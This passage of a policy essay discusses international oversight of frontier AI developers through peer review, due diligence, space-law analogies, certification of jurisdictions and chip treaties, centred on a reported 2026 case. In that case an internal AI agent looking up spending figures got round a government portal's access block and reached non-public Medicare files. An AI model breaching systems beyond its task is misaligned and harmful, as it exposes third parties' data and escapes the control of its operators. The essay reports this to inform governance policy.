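An affected state, or any five parties, could demand written answers within 14 days, without waiting for the next report, after a serious incident, a large jump in a model's capabilities or a cut in the regulator's powers. The nuclear convention allows special meetings, but only if a majority agrees. A lower threshold would be faster but easier to abuse, since a rival could send constant questions to harass another state. The secretariat would therefore need the power to reject requests with no factual basis.

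In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance on which updates it may make and which will require a new review. Rost considers this the standout innovation in the FDA's system. A frontier developer and its regulator could make a similar plan. Routine updates could go ahead, but giving a model unsupervised access to the internet, for example, would need a new safety case. The home state could then report on these plans and any breaches, but not on routine updates.

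#### Standing reviewers

A small permanent staff could follow each home state's regulator all year. It would notice if experienced people were leaving or if safety cases were getting less thorough, and it could start work within hours of an incident. Backovsky and Bryson's *Going Nuclear?* attributes much of the IAEA's success to a secretariat with technical skill and enough independence to contradict powerful members. In 2003, for example, the agency's director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, although the United States argued the opposite.

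Standing reviewers would be the fastest of the three, but home states are least likely to accept them. These states would have to give foreign officials continuous access to sensitive files. Reviewers who spend years with the same regulator may also start to sympathise with it. Annual reports with event-triggered questions seem a better way to start. A few permanent staff could run the system from outside and ask for more access later.

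### Is nuclear power the wrong comparison?

Many researchers think nuclear governance is a poor model for AI, but they are often criticising something other than reactor safety regulation. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field, covering subjects from the secrecy of the 1940s and the Cold War arms race to international agencies and power plant safety. Even a correct argument against copying arms control may have little to do with how regulators check a reactor.

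AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI differs from nuclear technology in three main ways. AI has far more uses. It doesn't depend on a scarce material such as enriched uranium, and chips are a poor substitute because people smuggle them and competitors learn to make them. A slightly better AI model is only slightly more useful, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, add that nuclear materials leave traces that inspectors can detect, while software doesn't.

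| Objection | Does it damage a safeguards model? | Does it damage a safety model? |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs no scarce material | Yes, because safeguards keep track of material | Hardly, because a regulator can supervise a company it already knows about |
| Software leaves no physical trace | Yes | Only if a developer or state hides a project |
| AI has too many uses | Yes, because civilian and military uses are hard to separate | Partly, because no single test covers them all |
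| Great powers can block enforcement | Yes | No, because there are no penalties to block |
| Nobody can prove that a model lacks a capability | Yes | Yes |
| AI changes too fast | Yes | Yes, though less for laws and regulators |
| Countries disagree about the danger | Yes | Yes |

Wasil gives examples of how hard international agreements are to enforce. The IAEA found Iran in violation of its obligations but had to leave the response to the UN Security Council and individual governments, and an agreement with Iran weakened after the United States withdrew from it. When the chemical weapons agency found Syria in violation, Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. A peer review convention avoids this problem only because it doesn't try to punish violations, so it won't reassure critics who want enforcement much.

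The alternatives these critics prefer are fairly close to the draft. AI Frontiers recommends standards organisations such as ICAO, which already audits its member states. Afina and Lewis suggest an agency inspired by the international panel on climate science, or an expanded role for the UN's telecommunications agency, whose radio rules governments revise at regular conferences. They think this would suit a fast-moving technology, but the conferences happen only every three or four years, so the radio rules are slow to change, a problem they share with the nuclear reviews.

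Defenders of the comparison have two main replies. Backovsky and Bryson point out that computation is physical too, since it requires chips, energy and buildings that governments can find. That helps answer the objection about traces, but finding the hardware doesn't show what a model can do. Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without being a template, because it also provides concepts, warnings about what won't work and examples of ambitious ideas that governments once took seriously. This is true, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since every difference can be counted as another lesson. A better test is whether the conditions that make nuclear peer review work, such as a shared fear of accidents, also exist in AI.

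Disagreement about the danger is therefore the most serious remaining objection. Wasil notes that governments needed a consensus about the threat before they could create the IAEA. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. That is harder to say after the incidents of 2026, which showed that AI agents can attack real companies without being told to, though not that they can cause a catastrophe. A safety convention needs less agreement than a ban or a pause would. Governments that disagree about whether AI could kill everyone might still agree that a regulator should see a developer's test results. But the parties to the nuclear safety convention agreed to it only after they had all seen Chernobyl's fallout cross borders.

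## What could other states do if a developer's home state does not act?

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking up figures on medical spending in Australia got into non-public files on a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Australia was an affected state, but it had no authority over how OpenAI tested its models because the company is American.

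An affected state can make a claim under international law, set conditions for companies that want to sell to its customers, or join other countries in restricting trade with a home state that regulates AI badly. All three options are least effective against the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

### The Medicare incident

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When the portal blocked access to some information, the agent found a way around the block. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The table uses Australian dates, which are sometimes a day ahead of American dates.

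| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the Australian Signals Directorate and takes the portal offline |
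| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, and then knew about it for at least 29 days without telling anyone in Australia. The message took the last nine days to pass through the Australian government.

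OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed contacting anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This dependence on OpenAI is more worrying than the delay. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations around the world. No affected state could do that search itself, because only the developer has the records. OpenAI did react faster the next time, telling the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

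On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. It did not publish the review's findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how the review divided the blame among OpenAI, an old website and a slow bureaucracy. The recommendations are public, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that they ask the government to consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a time limit, and to explore legal protection for developers that promptly report incidents and near misses.

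### What was Australia owed?

OpenAI surely owed Australia a prompt warning, but it is hard to find a law that required one. Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, accepts that the company did not intend the agent's actions but holds it responsible for telling the government once it knew. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion, according to LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website*.

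It is also unclear whether the breach was illegal in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics. That reason is slightly odd, since the prime minister had announced the breach at a press conference.

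Hacking laws generally assume that a person meant to get in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted the agent to enter the portal. The review therefore suggested a new offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A court would then examine the company's precautions without having to decide what anyone intended.

American law is not much clearer. The US law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) wrote in August that no court had ruled on whether the main US computer crime statute applies to frontier models. It thought a prosecutor could argue that a developer was reckless if it turned off a model's safeguards and set it to exploit software vulnerabilities. That description fits OpenAI's cyber tests better than the Medicare agent, whose task was to find some spending figures. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as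 a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, so it probably didn't require a report either, and any report would have gone to California rather than the Australian government.

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps remain in the liability of companies that develop AI models. Better liability law would help Australia recover its costs from OpenAI, but it would not settle whether the United States owed Australia anything for failing to supervise the company.

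### The duty of due diligence

International law requires states to exercise *due diligence*, meaning that a state must take reasonable care to prevent activities under its control from causing serious harm in other countries. It does not usually make a government responsible for everything that companies on its territory do. In the classic case, fumes from a smelter at Trail in British Columbia damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, although a private company owned the smelter.

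In 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines, but not that it had laid them. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the court added that due diligence requires states to adopt suitable rules and enforce them on both public and private operators.

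Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a state that acted as a reasonable government would have isn't in breach, even if an accident happens. What counts as reasonable depends on how dangerous the activity is and how much the state could have known. The UN's International Law Commission set out the details in draft articles in 2001, which would require a state to authorise hazardous activities in advance, assess the risk to other countries and notify them of it. The articles cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser but significant harm, which suits frontier AI. However, governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, and the articles apply only to harm through "physical consequences". Harm from an AI agent shutting down a power station might qualify, but harm from one reading files probably would not.

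The duty therefore applies to a developer only indirectly, through its home state. Australia would have had a weak claim in the Medicare case, because Albanese described the direct implications as minor and the government has since made the information public. The incident might matter more in a later case, because the United States now knows that an American company's internal tests can end up inside foreign government systems. It would have trouble claiming that it could not have foreseen a more serious breach.

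States also disagree about whether the general duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, but only as a voluntary norm. In a 2021 submission to the UN, the United States wrote that it had not found enough state practice to support such a general legal obligation. Australia could not easily get a ruling on this, because neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction. Australia could take proportionate countermeasures, such as suspending a trade obligation. But it would have to judge for itself that the United States had broken the law, and then deal with the American response.

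### Private companies in space

The law on space is much stricter. During negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. The result was Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which lets companies operate in space but makes states internationally responsible for their companies' activities there. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state.

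A state has this responsibility even when the operator is private. A later treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972, makes the launching state pay for damage its space object causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay 3 million.

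None of these rules apply to an ordinary AI developer, because they cover activities in outer space. A data centre in orbit would come closer, but its regulator would presumably focus on collisions and radio frequencies, not on harm the software might do to a website in Canberra.

Under a similar rule for AI, the United States would have had to authorise and supervise OpenAI's testing. If the rule included liability without fault, the United States would also have owed Australia the cost of the investigation, even if it had not been careless. Liability of this kind gives governments a good reason to prevent accidents by their companies.

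Continuing supervision of AI developers is harder to imagine. Rocket launches are few and visible, and a government can license each one. OpenAI's search for past incidents covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. A regulator could not approve each run, so it would have to supervise the company's controls and check a sample of the runs. Even the space rule leaves each government a lot of discretion. For years no US agency had clear authority over newer activities such as repairing satellites in orbit, although the treaty had required supervision since 1967.

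### Certifying countries

The most developed proposal for putting pressure on a home state is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues. They want an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, not companies or individual models. It would work roughly like this:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each jurisdiction has suitable rules and enforces them.
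3. Certified states ban imports of goods from uncertified jurisdictions if AI went into making them.
4. Certified states also stop exporting specialised AI hardware to those jurisdictions.

Steps 3 and 4 could be conditions of certification. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate, which should discourage members from leaving enforcement to others.

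The idea borrows from ICAO, IMO and FATF, and the trade rules would serve the same purpose as airline bans in aviation. Because the international body would certify countries rather than companies, it wouldn't need a laboratory that could test every model, and it would see fewer commercial secrets. A developer would also gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because it would lose its customers and its supply of chips. The disadvantage, as with the American ratings of aviation authorities, is that a careful company would suffer for its government's failings.

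The import rule would be very hard to apply as written. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. The authorities could make importers prove that their goods were made without uncertified models, as the United States has done since 2022 for goods that may involve forced labour in Xinjiang, but almost every product may soon involve some AI. A narrower ban on direct access to uncertified models through apps and cloud services would be easier to enforce and would still hurt developers.

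### What if the uncertified country is the main supplier?

Trager and colleagues' proposal depends on the uncertified country needing the others more than they need it. The table tests it on four cases.

| Uncertified country | What it would lose | What the others would lose | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state that hopes to attract developers with lax rules | Chips, customers and probably the developers | Very little | Strong |
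| A middle-sized state with one developer | Chips and much of the developer's market | A supplier they can replace | Fairly strong |
| China | Foreign customers and some hardware, though US export controls already restrict its supply | Cheap models and many manufactured goods | Uncertain |
| United States | Its developers' foreign revenue | Many of the best models, cloud services and chip designs | Weak, unless several large markets act together |

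The hardware rule would be nearly useless against the United States. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, although TSMC in Taiwan makes them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory cut off supplies to the United States, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and the US government already claims the power to control many chips made abroad with American technology. The import rule would leave certified countries without the best models, at least for a while, and their companies would complain that foreign competitors still had them.

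The United States can also cut off foreign users first, as it did with its June directive to Anthropic. Affected states want a home state to act quickly on a suspected danger, as the United States did, but their citizens and companies lost access to two models for 18 days, and their governments had no say in the decision. Before banning American models, a government should therefore find out how well its hospitals and businesses could manage without them.

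Certification could still work if it began before countries became so dependent, or if the United States helped to found the organisation. Both were true in aviation. Without American support, the proposal is most useful for stopping developers from moving to badly regulated countries, which would not have helped Australia.

### Conditions for doing business

States with large markets can act without a new treaty or the home state's consent. The European Commission can restrict a model that breaks the AI Act or withdraw it from the EU market, even if its developer is American. A developer has to weigh the cost of complying against the value of the market. Suppose full compliance would cost $2 billion a year, and each of several countries brings the developer $500 million a year in profit. The developer would rather leave one of those countries than comply, but if five acted together, it would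 stand to lose $2.5 billion a year by leaving. The EU already combines 27 national markets, so its threat to exclude a model is more credible than Australia's.

However, the AI Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Medicare agent was an internal model. Even once a model is released, withdrawing it from Europe only stops Europeans from using it. The developer could keep running it in California, and an agent there could still reach a European server, much as an old tanker banned from European ports can still sail past the coast.

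Australia is planning a broader rule, under which a new AI safety regulator would enforce standards on every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country, covering all stages of a model's development and deployment. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would have to manage serious risks, publish their safety plans, notify the government quickly of incidents and let outside experts test their systems. A company could therefore break Australian law through a test in San Francisco involving no Australian customers.

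Checking this from Australia would be difficult. In October a parliamentary committee recommended putting independent experts inside the leading companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training models in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia can bargain for this access because it is a possible location for training frontier models. The government has made the country less attractive to developers by refusing to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from its copyright laws, but it has good reasons for refusing.

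Foreign developers are also hard to penalise. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, thinks the companies are too rich for fines to work and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. That could deter executives more than fines would. But most of them live in the United States, and Australia could normally have them extradited only for conduct that is also a serious crime under American law.

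The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would welcome compulsory incident reporting, though it is easier to support a law before its costly requirements have been written. The US government may be less accommodating. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the US has already criticised Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

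### An inspecting agency and a chip treaty

Belfield proposes combining certification with inspection. An international agency would have a role like the IAEA's in safeguards, backed by a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without certified regulation would not be allowed to import advanced chips.

Withholding advanced chips from states that don't regulate their developers properly is easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with AI. Only a few companies can produce the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs many thousands of them and a lot of power. A state that regulated its developers properly would also get reliable access to chips. The NPT made a comparable offer when it promised states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology.

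But the NPT treats countries very unequally. States without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept them only voluntarily and on facilities they choose. A chip treaty could easily be just as unequal, with the United States deciding who gets chips and nobody able to withhold them from the United States. Such a treaty would be good at preventing a new developer from starting up in a country without a proper regulator, but the Medicare incident involved one of the world's leading developers, in the country that already had the most chips.

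Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI in a joint project. If Australia were a partner, it could ask about the project's tests as an insider. Countries outside the alliance would be no better off, and China would probably see the project as a reason to speed up its own work on frontier AI.

| Measure | Who would apply it | Would it have covered the Medicare incident? |
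|---|---|---|
| Due diligence claim | Australia | Probably not, because the harm was small |
| European market powers | European Commission, for incidents in the EU | Mostly not, because the model was unreleased |
| Australia's planned law | Australia's new regulator | Yes, if OpenAI wanted to keep operating there |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Certified states together | Only if the standards covered internal tests, and with little pressure on the United States |
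| Chip treaty | Chip-exporting states | Hardly, because the United States is the main one |

### Talks between the two main home states

The United States and China can each be harmed by the other's frontier developers, so they have reasons to deal with each other that they don't have with Australia. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments are probably some way from agreeing on what a regulator should be able to do,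 since they haven't settled on a name for the dialogue.

Even a modest agreement between rivals can be valuable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after their ships and aircraft had repeatedly come dangerously close. It set simple rules for manoeuvres and signals, and naval officers met every year to discuss violations. It needed no international inspectors, and neither side had to reveal how its weapons worked. A channel for reporting AI incidents could start similarly, with rules on which incidents to report and how soon.

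Other countries would benefit if an agreement between the United States and China prevented accidents, but they are not part of the talks. The agreement might require a warning when an American AI agent entered a Chinese network, but not when it entered an Australian network. The two governments could later open the agreement to other countries. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the NPT, which is why the treaty suited them so well, and most of the world eventually joined.

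### Would consequences drive the home states away?

One argument against penalties is that they could deter countries from joining. Countries with dangerous reactors joined the nuclear convention partly because it couldn't close them. The US government already objects to global governance of AI and is very unlikely to sign a treaty that would let other countries ban its most successful products. If the United States and China stayed out, the reviewers would lose access to the regulators that matter most. Penalties could also undermine the review for countries that did join, because officials will admit fewer weaknesses if they expect to lose a market for doing so.

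Supporters of penalties reply that a review without consequences works only on governments that already want good regulation. Those governments will answer questions and fix problems, but they might have done so anyway. A government that has decided to protect its developers from regulation can send a vague report or not attend. Leniency also doesn't guarantee that states will remain members. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, although WHO has no power to penalise its members.

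The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that penalties can make a treaty more attractive. Its members banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined, which made staying out expensive, and eventually every country in the UN joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit. Certification of jurisdictions would also penalize staying out, because a country that left would be just as uncertified as one that failed its review. But the United States, a major producer of the chemicals, supported the ozone treaty from the start, whereas a certification club for AI might have to begin without the largest AI producer.

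The objection about driving states away is therefore stronger against a treaty that penalises the American government than against conditions on American companies. OpenAI can warn the Australian government within 48 hours, or let Australia's AI Safety Institute test a model, without the United States joining anything. Affected states would do better to start with conditions on companies, preferably the same ones in several countries so that no developer can easily leave any one country. These states might still need American permission to test a model before its release, depending on what the unpublished US framework says about foreign governments.
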